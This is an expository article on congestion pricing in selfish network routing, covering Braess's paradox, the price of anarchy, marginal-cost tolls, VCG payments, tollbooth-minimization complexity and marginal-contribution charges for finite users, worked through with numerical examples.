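# Marginal-contribution payments in network routing: charging selfish users for the delay they cause others

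## The routing problem and what a payment has to achieve

In selfish routing, each user of a congested network, such as a driver on a road or a sender of data on the Internet, picks the route that is quickest for themselves. Users slow down others on the same link but have no reason to take that delay into account, so total travel time is usually higher than it would be if someone assigned the routes. Economists, transport researchers and computer scientists have studied one remedy in particular, charging each user for the delay they cause others.

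The charge can be a toll that everyone who uses a link pays, or a personal bill that a central operator works out from what all the users report about their trips. The best-known rule for such bills is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Tolls are more familiar in practice. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) lists Stockholm, Singapore, Bergen and London among the cities that charge for congestion.

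### Ten drivers and two roads

Suppose ten drivers make the same trip every morning. Road A is wide and always takes 10 minutes. Road B is more direct but narrow, and takes x minutes when x drivers use it.

We first treat the drivers as a continuous flow of ten units, so that no single driver affects the traffic. Road B takes less than 10 minutes as long as anyone is still on road A, so everyone ends up on B. The trip then takes 10 minutes, for a total of 100 driver-minutes. An operator who could assign the routes would do better. With x drivers on B, the total is x² + 10(10 − x), which is lowest at x = 5, where it is 25 + 50 = 75. Nobody is worse off, since the five drivers on A still need 10 minutes and the five on B now need only 5. But this split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because those on A can halve their travel time by switching to B.

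With ten whole drivers the arithmetic changes slightly, because a driver who moves from A to B makes B a minute slower and has to take that minute into account.

| Drivers on B | Time on B | Total time | Time for a driver who moves from A to B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 6 | no |
| 8 | 8 | 84 | 9 | no |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 10 | yes |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | (nobody left on A) | yes |

When nine drivers use B, the tenth gains nothing by joining them, because B would then take 10 minutes as well. So there are two stable outcomes, with total travel times of 91 and 100 minutes, whereas the continuous version has only one.

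### The general model

A network is a set of points with one-way links between them. Each user travels from an origin to a destination along a route, which is a chain of links. Each link has a latency function, which gives the travel time on the link for a given amount of traffic. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, assumes that latency functions are continuous, never negative and never decreasing, and most of the literature does the same. A flow states how much traffic takes each route. The amount of traffic between each origin and destination is fixed, regardless of congestion. Total travel time is the sum, over all links, of the traffic on the link times its latency.

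Two versions of the model differ in the size of the users. In the small-user (nonatomic) model, traffic is a continuous flow and no single user affects congestion. The finite-user (atomic) model has a countable number of users, each of whom adds noticeable delay. In both models, a selfish equilibrium is a routing in which no user can lower their cost by changing only their own route. For small users, this means every route in use is at least as quick as any other route between the same two points. A user in the finite-user model compares the time on their current route with the time another route would take once they joined it. The system optimum is the routing with the lowest total travel time or, where users value time differently, the lowest total value of the time spent.

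The model fits data networks as well as roads. It applies directly to networks that use source routing, where the sender picks the whole path. Internet routers usually forward data along the path of least total length, and Roughgarden notes that this produces the same outcome as selfish routing if the "length" of each link is its current latency.

A potential function helps show why equilibrium and optimum differ. For small users, it is the sum, over all links, of the area under each link's latency function from zero to the current traffic. The selfish equilibria are exactly the flows that minimize this sum. In the ten-driver example the sum is 10(10 − x) + x²/2, which keeps falling until all ten units are on B. Total travel time is 10(10 − x) + x², which is lowest at five. The two expressions differ only in the weight they give to congestion on B. Because the potential is convex, each link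 has the same latency in every selfish equilibrium of the small-user model, and total travel time is also the same.

For a finite number of users of equal size, Robert Rosenthal found a similar function in 1973. It replaces the area with the sum of the latencies the link would have with one user, with two, and so on up to the present number. When one user changes route, this sum changes by exactly as much as that user's own travel time. Selfish improvements therefore cannot cycle and must end at an equilibrium. For the ten drivers, the sum is 55 with ten on B, 55 with nine and 56 with eight, which is why there are two stable outcomes. When users differ in size, there may be no equilibrium. Roughgarden gives a network in which two users, one with twice the traffic of the other, never settle on any pair of routes, although an equilibrium always exists if the latencies are linear.

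### Braess's network

In the ten-driver example, the operator's routing helps only half of the drivers. In 1968, Dietrich Braess published an example in which selfish choice makes everybody worse off. The version below is a later simplification that is now the usual one.

One unit of traffic, made up of many small users, travels from s to t along two routes, one through v and the other through w. The links from s to v and from w to t each take time x, where x is the traffic on that link. The links from v to t and from s to w always take time 1. The traffic splits evenly between the routes, so each user's trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

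Now add a link from v to w that takes no time. While the traffic is still split evenly, the route from s to v to w to t takes only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, so users switch to it until all of them use it. Both congestible links then take 1, and the trip takes 2. No user can save time by switching back alone, since each of the old routes now also takes 2. The best possible time is still 3/2, and users could achieve it by all ignoring the new link.

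Braess's network is useful for judging payments because everyone has the same delay at the optimum, so a planner who restores that optimum does not have to decide who gets the fast road.

### How much there is to gain

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst selfish equilibrium divided by the total in the system optimum. For a class of networks, it is the largest such ratio in the class. The price of stability is defined the same way, but with the best selfish equilibrium. In the example with ten indivisible drivers, the worst equilibrium gives a ratio of 100/75, or 4/3, and the best gives 91/75, or about 1.21. In the small-user model, the two ratios are equal because all equilibria have the same total travel time.

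The ratio in Braess's network is also 4/3 (2 to 3/2). Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy in the small-user model is at most 4/3 for any network whose latency functions are all linear (of the form ax + b, with a and b not negative).

A short proof starts by freezing every link's latency at its equilibrium value. At those frozen latencies the equilibrium flow already uses only the quickest routes, so no other flow, the system optimum included, has a lower total. Write f for the equilibrium traffic on a link and g for the traffic on it in the optimum. At frozen latencies the link contributes (af + b)g to the total of the optimum, and

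(af + b)g = (ag + b)g + a(f − g)g.

The first term on the right is the link's contribution to the optimal total. The second term is at most af²/4, since (f − g)g is largest when g is half of f, and af²/4 is at most a quarter of (af + b)f, the link's contribution to the equilibrium total. Summed over all links, the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. On road B, f is 10 and g is 5, so the second term is 25, exactly a quarter of the road's contribution of 100 to the equilibrium total. The ten-driver example therefore has the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal total possible in a linear network.

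By the theorem, no toll can cut total travel time by more than a quarter when latencies are linear and users are small. Tolls can save more when latencies are steeper. If road B took 10(x/10)^p minutes, everyone would still use it, but for large p, removing a few drivers would cut its travel time almost to zero. The ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time therefore grows without limit as p increases. For polynomial latencies of degree four, Roughgarden's general formula gives a ratio of about 2.15. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, however steep the latencies, selfish routing never takes more total time than the best routing of twice as much traffic, which suggests building capacity as an alternative to charging.

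The worst case is more serious when the number of users is finite. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that the ratio for linear latencies and users of equal size is at most 5/2. A triangle of points u, v and w reaches this ratio. The links from u to v, from u to w, and between v and w in both directions take x units of time when x users are on them, and the two links back to u take no time. Four users want to go from u to v, from u to w, from v to w and from w to v. If all go directly, each needs one unit of time and the total is 4. If all detour through the third point, they need 3, 3, 2 and 2, a total of 10, but no user gains by switching alone to the direct route. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of stability of this network is 1, and its users need to coordinate on the better outcome rather than be given a new incentive. A payment in the finite-user model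 may therefore have to remove bad equilibria as well as make the good one stable.

### Where tolls and VCG payments come from

The two-road example goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who described carts on two roads in a paragraph of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou gave no numbers, but observed that a well-chosen tax could move a few carts from one road to the other, greatly easing the first while barely slowing the second. Surveys of transport economics treat the passage as the origin of congestion pricing. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, disagrees, arguing that Pigou meant it to illustrate a mistaken claim about industries with rising costs, and dropped it from later editions after Frank Knight showed in 1924 that a private owner of the narrow road would choose to set the efficient toll. McDonald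 grants that the passage is correct when read on its own, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s. In the same decade Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, set out two rules by which traffic might divide among routes. Under the first, journey times are equal, which is the selfish equilibrium; under the second, the average journey time is lowest, which is the system optimum. Wardrop thought the first likely in practice and the second more efficient, though the gain was not very great in a hypothetical case with three routes. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which became a book in 1956, extended the analysis to whole networks. They proved that equilibria exist, and that the optimum becomes an equilibrium if the toll on each congested link equals the delay one more user causes the others there.

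VCG payments have a separate origin in auction theory. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) took up the economist A. P. Lerner's suggestion, not yet worked out in detail, that a state agency might correct imperfect markets. The result was a pricing rule under which bidders do best to report their true values, even though they know the reports will decide who gets what. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, write that the discovery went largely unnoticed for a decade. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended the idea beyond the sale of a single item. Vickrey also complained in 1963 that "in no other major area are pricing practices so irrational" as in urban transportation, a remark that opens the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Economically Optimal Transport Prices and Markets*.

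### Two questions about incentives

Tolls and VCG payments grew out of different problems that are easily confused. One is to find payments that lead selfish users to take the optimal routes. Payments support a routing if that routing is a selfish equilibrium once users have to pay them. To find payments that support the optimum, the operator has to know the optimum, which requires knowing the latency functions, the demand and perhaps each user's value of time (the money a user would pay to save one unit of travel time).

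The other problem is that only the users may know some of these things, in which case the operator has to ask them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the beginning of mechanism design to the 1960 work of Leonid Hurwicz, who defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns them into an outcome. A mechanism is truthful if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

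A payment can support the optimum without being truthful. Suppose the operator wants to give the five places on road B to the drivers whose time is worth most, asks everyone for their value of time, and charges each user of B for five minutes at the rate that user reported. If the reports are honest, a driver on B spends 5 minutes and pays the equivalent of 5 more, which is no worse than 10 minutes on A. A driver who moved from A to B would spend 6 minutes and pay for 5. Nobody wants to move, so the payments support the optimum. But a driver whose time is worth a dollar a minute can lower the payment from $5 to $3 by reporting 60 cents, as long as that is still among the five highest reports.

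A payment rule can also encourage honest reports without giving drivers a reason to follow their assigned routes. Suppose each driver's bill depends only on the reports, and the operator can only recommend a road. Even if honesty is every driver's best policy when all follow the advice, a driver sent to A can take B, arrive in 6 minutes instead of 10, and owe the same amount. The operator must either enforce the assigned routes or base the payment on the road the driver actually takes. A posted toll avoids this problem and requires no reports from drivers, but the operator must then get the necessary information in some other way.

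### Two meanings of total cost

A payment that supports the optimum may still leave users no better off once their payments are counted. Suppose road B in the small-user version of the example has a toll worth 5 minutes. Half of the traffic stays on B, where the trip takes 5 minutes and the toll adds the equivalent of 5 more, and half goes to A, where the trip takes 10. Total travel time falls from 100 to 75, but travel time plus payments is still 100, and every driver is as badly off as before the toll.

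Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, distinguish total latency, which is travel time alone, from cost, which is travel time plus payments. Total latency is the right measure if the money goes back to the users in some form, since a toll is then only a transfer. In the example, the revenue is worth 25 minutes, and refunding it equally would lower each driver's net cost from 10 minutes to 7.5. If no refund is possible, the payments are a real loss to users and belong in the total. Cole and colleagues mention networks where refunds would be impractical or too expensive, and charges that consist of waiting time, which cannot be refunded.

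## Setting link tolls for many small users

In the ten-driver example, a toll worth 5 minutes on road B brings about the system optimum. An operator can calculate such tolls for any network of small users. The operator first finds the flow with the lowest total travel time. If a link carries f units of traffic in that flow and has latency function ℓ, the toll on the link is

f × ℓ′(f),

where ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ, the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. This is the marginal-cost toll. The derivative measures how much an extra unit of traffic delays each user of the link, and f is the amount of traffic that suffers the delay. The toll comes out in units of time, so the operator multiplies it by the users' value of time to get a price.

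### Why the toll supports the optimum

A link with traffic f and travel time ℓ(f) contributes fℓ(f) to total travel time. As f grows, this contribution rises at the rate ℓ(f) + fℓ′(f), where ℓ(f) is the added user's own travel time and fℓ′(f) is the delay that user causes everyone else on the link. This rate is the link's marginal cost, and the marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its links.

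At the system optimum, every route in use has a marginal cost no higher than that of any other route between the same two points. If some users took route P while another route Q between the same points had a lower marginal cost, moving a little traffic from P to Q would reduce total travel time. This is impossible because the optimum already minimizes total travel time.

Similarly, in a selfish equilibrium with tolls, every route in use has total latency plus tolls no higher than any other route between the same points. If the toll on each link is fℓ′(f), where f is the link's traffic in the optimal flow, then the link's latency plus toll at that flow equals its marginal cost. The optimal flow is therefore an equilibrium, and no user can gain by switching routes.

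The tolled network also has no equilibrium worse than the optimal one. As in a network without tolls, each link has the same latency in every equilibrium. On a link with a positive toll, latency is rising at the optimal level of traffic, so no other level of traffic gives the same latency. Every equilibrium therefore puts the same traffic on the tolled links and raises the same revenue. The sum of travel time and tolls is also the same in every equilibrium, so total travel time is too. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) expresses this result as a price of anarchy of one and contrasts it with the finite-user model, where marginal-cost tolls can make the worst case worse than it is without tolls.

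### Three calculations

Road B takes x minutes with x drivers on it, so the derivative of its travel time is 1. Five drivers use it in the optimum, so the toll is 5 × 1 = 5 minutes. Road A always takes 10 minutes, so its toll is zero.

The f in the formula has to be the optimal traffic, which may be very different from the traffic before the toll. All ten drivers use B when it is free, so an operator who used that traffic for f would charge 10 minutes. The toll alone would then equal the travel time on A, so everyone would move to A and total travel time would stay at 100 minutes.

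In Braess's network, the two links with latency x, from s to v and from w to t, each carry 1/2 of the traffic in the optimum, so each has a toll of 1/2. The other three links have constant latencies, so they have no toll. A user on either outer route has a delay of 3/2 and pays a toll of 1/2, for a total of 2. The route through the middle link has a delay of 1, but it uses both tolled links, so its total is also 2 and nobody has a reason to switch.

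For real roads, planners often use a formula that the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads put forward in 1964. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give its general form as T(1 + α(f/c)^β), where T is the travel time on the empty road, c is the road's capacity, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The standard values are 0.15 and 4, so that travel time is

T(1 + 0.15(f/c)⁴).

The derivative is 0.6T f³/c⁴. Multiplying by f gives a toll of 0.6T(f/c)⁴, which is four times the excess delay 0.15T(f/c)⁴ because the exponent in the formula is four. A road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 when traffic equals capacity, and the toll is then worth 6 minutes.

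*System Optimum, Price of Anarchy, and Congestion Pricing*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, converts this to money by writing a traveler's cost as γ times travel time plus the toll, where γ is the value of a minute. If an hour is worth $20, the toll at capacity is $2. The table gives the toll for the same road at other levels of optimal traffic.

| Optimal traffic as a share of capacity | Travel time (minutes) | Toll (minutes) | Toll at $20 an hour |
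|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 2.5 | $0.82 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | $2.00 |
| 1.2 | 13.1 | 12.4 | $4.15 |
| 1.5 | 17.6 | 30.4 | $10.13 |

The toll rises much faster than the travel time. When traffic increases from capacity to one and a half times capacity, the trip takes about 6 minutes longer, but the toll becomes five times as high.

### Fixed tolls and tolls that follow the traffic

The operator calculates the tolls described so far once, from the optimal flow, and does not adjust them as traffic changes. This requires knowing the demand. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a wrong estimate with an example, adapted here to the ten drivers. An operator who expects only 2.5 drivers would want all of them on road B and would set a toll of 2.5 minutes. If ten turn up, they use B until its travel time plus the toll reaches 10 minutes, which happens with 7.5 drivers on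 it. Total travel time is then 81.25, which is better than the 100 without a toll but worse than the optimal 75.

Alternatively, the operator can vary the toll with traffic, charging xℓ′(x) when the current traffic on a link is x. On road B, the toll is x minutes when x drivers use it, so drivers behave as if the road took 2x minutes. They stop joining it when 2x reaches 10, at five drivers. The operator does not need to know in advance how many drivers will come.

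The potential function of the small-user model shows why this works in general. Selfish users minimize this function, which is the sum, over all links, of the area under the cost they face. With the moving toll, that cost is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), and the area under it from zero to the current traffic x is xℓ(x), the link's contribution to total travel time. So with the toll, selfish users minimize total travel time.

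To set a moving toll, an operator needs only the link's own latency function and a count of the traffic on it. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, call such tolls network-agnostic and point out that they keep working when bad weather or construction changes the network. Fixed tolls lack this advantage. If the operator sets each one from the link's latency function alone, there is some set of parallel roads on which the tolls make congestion worse than having no tolls, even if all users value time equally. Some networks do have fixed tolls that suit every level of demand, but finding them takes knowledge of the whole network. Both kinds of toll depend on the derivative of the latency function, so the operator must know how travel time responds to traffic.

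A moving toll changes as drivers react to it, so traffic might not settle. Maggistro and Como (2018), in *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls*, modeled drivers who revise their routes gradually and tolls that adjust to traffic immediately. If drivers revise slowly enough and rarely choose a worse route by mistake, traffic ends up close to the system optimum from any starting point. In a simulation with five links and three routes, traffic reached equilibrium after 217 units of time with moving tolls and after 250 with fixed ones. The fixed tolls were the correct ones, calculated with full knowledge of demand, so the simulation measures only how much sooner traffic reaches equilibrium with moving tolls.

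Drivers may dislike a price that changes while they are deciding. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) studies tolls that adjust more slowly than traffic. In its model, travelers arrive and leave at random and choose among parallel links based on current travel times and tolls. Traffic and tolls still end up near their optimal values, so an operator of parallel roads could change prices in occasional steps. The result does not cover more complicated networks.

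### When the formula fails

Besides demand, the calculation relies on the shape of the latency functions and on how users trade time for money.

A latency function with a kink has no derivative there, and the optimum may fall on the kink. Suppose road B takes 4 minutes with up to five drivers and 2 minutes more for each additional driver. The best split is again five and five, with a total travel time of 70 minutes. The slope is 0 just below five drivers, so the formula gives a toll of zero, and eight drivers take B, which raises its travel time to 10 minutes. The slope is 2 just above five drivers, so the formula gives a toll of 10, and no one takes B. Total travel time is 100 minutes in both cases. A toll of 6 would produce the right split, since 4 + 6 = 10, but the operator has to find it by comparing the two roads.

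The formula is also simpler to use if the total delay on each link, fℓ(f), is convex, meaning that the marginal cost never falls as traffic grows. Fixed tolls support the optimum even without convexity, and Cole and colleagues state this result for differentiable latency functions in general. But the operator has to find the optimum first, and without convexity a flow can satisfy the marginal-cost condition without being optimal. Tolls that adjust as traffic changes can then leave traffic stuck at such a flow.

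Suppose road B takes 2 minutes with up to two drivers, 2 minutes more for each additional driver up to five, and 8 minutes with five or more (with the corners slightly rounded so that the derivative exists). The best arrangement sends all ten drivers along B, for a total travel time of 80 minutes. But with three drivers on B, the trip takes 4 minutes and the moving toll is 3 × 2 = 6, so time plus toll is 10, the same as on A. A fourth driver would raise B's time and toll, so traffic can stay at this split indefinitely, with a total travel time of 82 minutes. A fixed toll based on the true optimum would be zero, and everyone would take B.

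Few roads have a latency that levels off like this, and the standard road formula always gives convex total delay. Mixed traffic is a more practical concern. Self-driving cars may be able to follow each other closely, in which case adding one slows a road less than adding an ordinary car. If travel time is ax + by with x ordinary and y self-driving cars, total delay is (x + y)(ax + by), which is not convex unless a and b are equal. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) proves that marginal-cost tolls do not always produce the optimum in such networks, even when each type of vehicle has its own toll.

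Finally, all users must value time at the same rate. A $5 toll is equivalent to 5 minutes for a driver who values time at $1 a minute but only 2.5 minutes for one who values it at $2, so no single toll equals the marginal delay for both. Brown and Marden give a network where marginal-cost tolls raise total travel time from 4 to 5 because half the traffic ignores them.

Whether people can cancel their trips matters less. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) still calls marginal-cost tolling the standard remedy, and it gives an example in which travelers may stay at home. Half of them travel when the latency is x. The toll raises their cost to 2x and only a third travel, which is the best outcome when the value of the trips is also counted.

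### Other tolls that give the same flow

Other tolls besides marginal-cost tolls can support the optimum. In Braess's network, the operator could charge 1/2 on the middle link and nothing elsewhere. When traffic splits evenly between the two outer routes, the route through the middle has a delay of 1 and a toll of 1/2, for a total of 3/2, the same as each outer route. Cole and colleagues compare the two solutions. Every trip takes 3/2 in both, but everyone also pays 1/2 with marginal-cost tolls, while nobody pays the middle-link toll because nobody uses that link.

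The IISc lecture has a version of Braess's network with a larger difference in revenue. Six travelers go from s to t. The links from s to v and from w to t take 10x, the other two outer links take 50 + x, and the middle link takes 10 + x. Without tolls, two travelers use each of the three routes and every trip takes 92. In the optimum, three travelers use each outer route and every trip takes 83. The marginal-cost tolls are 30 on the links with latency 10x and 3 on those with latency 50 + x, so each traveler pays 33 and the operator collects 198. A single toll of 13 on the middle link also works, but it collects nothing because no one uses that link in the optimum. The route through it takes 70 at the optimal flow, and the toll raises its total to 83, the same as the outer routes.

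Suppose each link's latency is fixed at its value in the optimal flow. The tolls that support that flow are those for which the latency plus tolls on each route in use is no greater than on any other route between the same two points. Because the latencies are constants, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the tolls.

For the original Braess's network, write a and b for the tolls on the route through v, from s to v and from v to t. Write c and d for the tolls on the route through w, from s to w and from w to t, and m for the toll on the middle link. Both outer routes are in use and take 3/2, so their tolls have to be equal:

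a + b = c + d.

The middle route takes 1 and must cost at least as much as the outer ones, so 1 + a + m + d ≥ 3/2 + a + b, or

m + d − b ≥ 1/2.

The marginal-cost tolls (a = d = 1/2, the rest zero) and the single toll m = 1/2 both satisfy the two conditions. So does any weighted average of these two sets of tolls, such as a = d = m = 1/4.

Large networks have too many routes to list, but the operator can write the same conditions link by link. The operator assigns each point v a number D(v), the smallest total of latency and tolls on any route from the origin to v. For every link from v to w, D(w) − D(v) must be no more than the link's latency plus its toll, and must equal that sum if the link carries traffic. Each origin needs its own set of these numbers.

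The valid tolls therefore form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Harks, Kleinert and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints*, credit this description to Bergendorff, Hearn and Ramana and to Larsson and Patriksson, who published it in the late 1990s. The operator can choose among the valid tolls to meet a further goal, such as minimizing revenue. Revenue is each link's toll times its optimal traffic, summed over all links, so minimizing it is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) notes that Robert Dial devised special algorithms for this problem.

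The minimum revenue can be above zero. In the ten-driver example, drivers use both roads and B is 5 minutes faster, so the toll on B must be exactly 5 minutes higher than the toll on A. If tolls cannot be negative, the operator must collect at least 25 driver-minutes from the five drivers on B. An operator who can also pay drivers could charge each driver on B 2.5 minutes and pay each driver on A the same amount, for a net revenue of zero.

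Valid tolls can also have other equilibria that are worse than the optimum. Suppose one road always takes 5 minutes and another always takes 8. A toll equivalent to 3 minutes on the faster road satisfies the inequalities, since that road is still no worse than the slower one. But drivers are then indifferent between the roads, so any split is an equilibrium. Marginal-cost tolls avoid this problem because they never charge for a link with constant latency. An operator who picks other tolls should check for such ties.

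### Using the fewest toll points

In the standard road formula, travel time rises with every additional car, so marginal-cost pricing puts a toll on every link that carries traffic. That could mean hundreds of toll points in a city. *Computational Methods for Congestion Toll Pricing Models*, by Hearn, Bai and Yildirim, therefore lists minimizing the number of toll booths, as well as minimizing the tolls, among an operator's possible goals when choosing between valid tolls.

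Minimizing the number of tolled links is much harder than minimizing revenue, because each link either has a toll or does not. The usual formulation adds a yes-or-no variable for each link to the linear inequalities and allows a positive toll only where the variable is "yes". MIPLIB's *MINTB*, part of a library of test problems for optimization software, applies this formulation to three models based on real road networks. The Sioux Falls model needs tolls on 32 of its 76 links, and the model of Hull in Canada on only 39 of 798. The Stockholm model, with 962 links, is harder to solve. The best solution in the 2010 version of the library had 133 toll points, but the lower bound was only 103. MIPLIB still lists the Stockholm problem as open, with a best solution of 121 from July 2024.

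Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova proved in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 1.1377 of the fewest toll points. This is true even with linear latencies and a single origin and destination.

The proof that finding the fewest tolls is hard starts from vertex cover, a standard hard problem of finding the fewest points in a graph such that every edge has a chosen point on at least one end. The proof replaces each point with a small piece of road network that needs either one toll in the middle or two tolls at the sides. Each edge becomes a pair of shortcuts between two such pieces. If the shortcuts themselves have no tolls, drivers will stay off them only if at least one of the two pieces has tolls at the sides. A graph with n points whose smallest cover has x points therefore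 becomes a network that needs n + x tolls, so a fast way to find the fewest tolls would also solve vertex cover quickly.

Basu and colleagues also give an exact algorithm for series-parallel networks, which consist of links joined end to end or side by side. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of links. Braess's network is not series-parallel, because the middle link connects two otherwise separate routes.

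An operator may also have to accept less than the full optimum because it can put tolls on only some links. London and Stockholm charge for access to the city center, and Bergen built a ring of toll stations, so none of them can charge for every congested street. Harks and colleagues studied how to minimize total travel time under this kind of limit. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best one. Their practical methods repeatedly raise tolls on permitted links that have more traffic than in the system optimum and lower tolls on those that have less. On most of the large networks they tested, tolls on a small number of links significantly reduced total travel time.

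## Charging a finite number of users for the delay they add

The toll formula in the last section treats traffic as a continuous flow. This works well for a highway, but a few vehicles can noticeably slow a narrow street in a city center, as Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, point out. When the number of users is finite, an operator can calculate exactly how much delay each of them adds. If x users are on a link, any one of them raises the travel time of the other x − 1 from ℓ(x − 1) to ℓ(x). The marginal-contribution charge on the link is therefore

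(x − 1)(ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)).

For large x this charge is close to xℓ′(x), the small-user toll that varies with the traffic. With few users the two differ noticeably, because the marginal-contribution charge leaves out the delay that users cause themselves. Someone alone on a link, for example, pays nothing. The charge also holds the other users' routes fixed, whereas a VCG payment accounts for how the operator would reroute them if the user were absent.

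### Why the optimum is stable

A user's cost on a link is the travel time plus the charge:

ℓ(x) + (x − 1)(ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)) = xℓ(x) − (x − 1)ℓ(x − 1).

The first term on the right is the link's contribution to total travel time with the user on it, and the second is its contribution without the user. Summed over the links of a route, the user's cost equals total travel time minus what the total would be if that user stayed at home and nobody else changed route. The user's choice of route does not affect this second total, so when one user switches routes, that user's cost changes by exactly as much as total travel time.

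The six-traveler version of Braess's network illustrates this. At the optimum, three travelers use each outer route and every trip takes 83. The charge is 2 × 10 = 20 on the links with latency 10x and 2 × 1 = 2 on those with latency 50 + x, so each traveler's cost is 83 + 22 = 105. If a traveler on the route through v switches to the middle route, the first link still costs 30 + 20. The middle link, with latency 10 + x, costs 11 with no charge, and the last link, which now has four users, costs 40 + 30. The traveler's cost rises by 26, to 131. Total travel time also rises by 26, from 498 to 524.

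At the system optimum, no change of route can lower total travel time, so no user can lower their own cost. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. Meir and Parkes, in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, trace this result to Sandholm's *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005) and say that several later papers on tolls overlooked it. Total travel time now replaces Rosenthal's function as the potential, so selfish switches still end at an equilibrium.

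The argument also holds when users differ in size. Without charges, two users of different sizes may never settle on a pair of routes, but if each pays for the delay it causes the other, the optimum is an equilibrium. The operator does not have to calculate the optimum, as with the small-user toll that varies with traffic.

In the ten-driver example, the charge on road B is x − 1 when x drivers use it, so each has a cost of 2x − 1. With five drivers on B, the charge is 4 and the cost is 9, compared with 10 on road A. No driver on A would switch, because a sixth driver on B would have a cost of 11. This even split is the only equilibrium, because with fewer than five drivers on B, a driver from A could join them at a cost of at most 9, and with more than five, each driver on B would have a cost of at least 11 and want to leave.

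The small-user toll is slightly too high here. It would charge x minutes on B, so a driver who joined four others there would face a 5-minute toll and a 5-minute trip. That equals the 10 minutes on A, so a split with four drivers on B and six on A would also be stable, with a total travel time of 76 minutes instead of 75. A fixed toll on B makes the even split the only equilibrium if it is more than 4 and less than 5 minutes.

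Meir and Parkes note that the charge works this well whenever all users choose among the same parallel links. If the total delay on each link is convex, a split of users that can't be improved by moving any one user to another link is the best possible split.

### Bad equilibria that survive the charge

In other networks, users can get stuck in a routing that no one can improve alone, although several users could improve it together.

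Suppose two users travel to the same destination from different starting points. Each has a direct road, but can also take two otherwise empty roads to the other's starting point and continue on the other's direct road. Every road takes x minutes with x users on it. If both go directly, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 2, which is the optimum. If both take the detour, each user is alone on three roads, so each trip takes 3 minutes, neither user pays a charge, and the total is 6.

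A user who returns to the direct road shares it with the other user, so the trip takes 2 minutes and the charge is 1. The cost is 3, the same as the detour. Neither user gains by returning, so the detours are an equilibrium. Without the charge, returning would cost only 2, and both users would do it. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* gives a two-user network with the same totals in the worst equilibrium, 2 without the charge and 6 with it.

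If the operator collected only 90 percent of the charge, returning would cost 2.9 and the detours would no longer be stable. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, studies users who give others' costs a weight r, from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (full consideration). Charging a fraction r of the marginal-contribution charge creates the same incentives. The potential function is then a weighted average, with weight 1 − r on Rosenthal's function and r on total travel time. Milchtaich finds that in some games inefficient equilibria exist only when r is large, even if latencies are linear and all users have the same choice of routes.

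Milchtaich also identifies a condition, flow monotonicity, that rules this out. It depends only on which routes are open to the users, not on the latency functions. The problem also disappears if latencies are linear and each user can divide traffic among several routes, as a company with a fleet of trucks could. Total travel time is then the same in every equilibrium for a given r, and it never rises as r increases.

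The charge can also fail to remove a bad equilibrium that exists without it. In the triangle network described earlier, four users have a total travel time of 4 minutes if they all go directly and 10 minutes if they all detour through the third point. When all four detour, the user going from u to v by way of w shares the first link with one other user (2 minutes plus a charge of 1) and is alone on the second (1 minute), for a cost of 4. The direct link already has two users, so switching to it would cost 5 (3 minutes plus a charge of 2). Without the charge, both routes would take this user 3 minutes, so the charge makes an indifferent user prefer the detour. The user going from u to w is in the same position, and the other two users are indifferent even with the charge, so the equilibrium with a total of 10 minutes survives.

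### What an operator can do with knowledge of the whole network

The marginal-contribution charge is a local toll, meaning the toll on each link depends only on that link's latency function and traffic. An example from Meir and Parkes shows why this is a limitation. Link a always takes 2 minutes, and links b and c each take x minutes when carrying x users. User 1 can take a or b, user 2 can take b or c, and user 3 can take only c. The optimum puts one user on each link, for a total travel time of 4 minutes.

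If user 1 takes b and the others share c, the total is 5 minutes. User 2 would still share a link after moving to b, so any toll that treats b and c alike leaves user 2 indifferent. User 1 has no reason to leave b, which takes 1 minute, for a link that takes 2. The bad routing is therefore stable under every local toll that charges nothing to a lone user.

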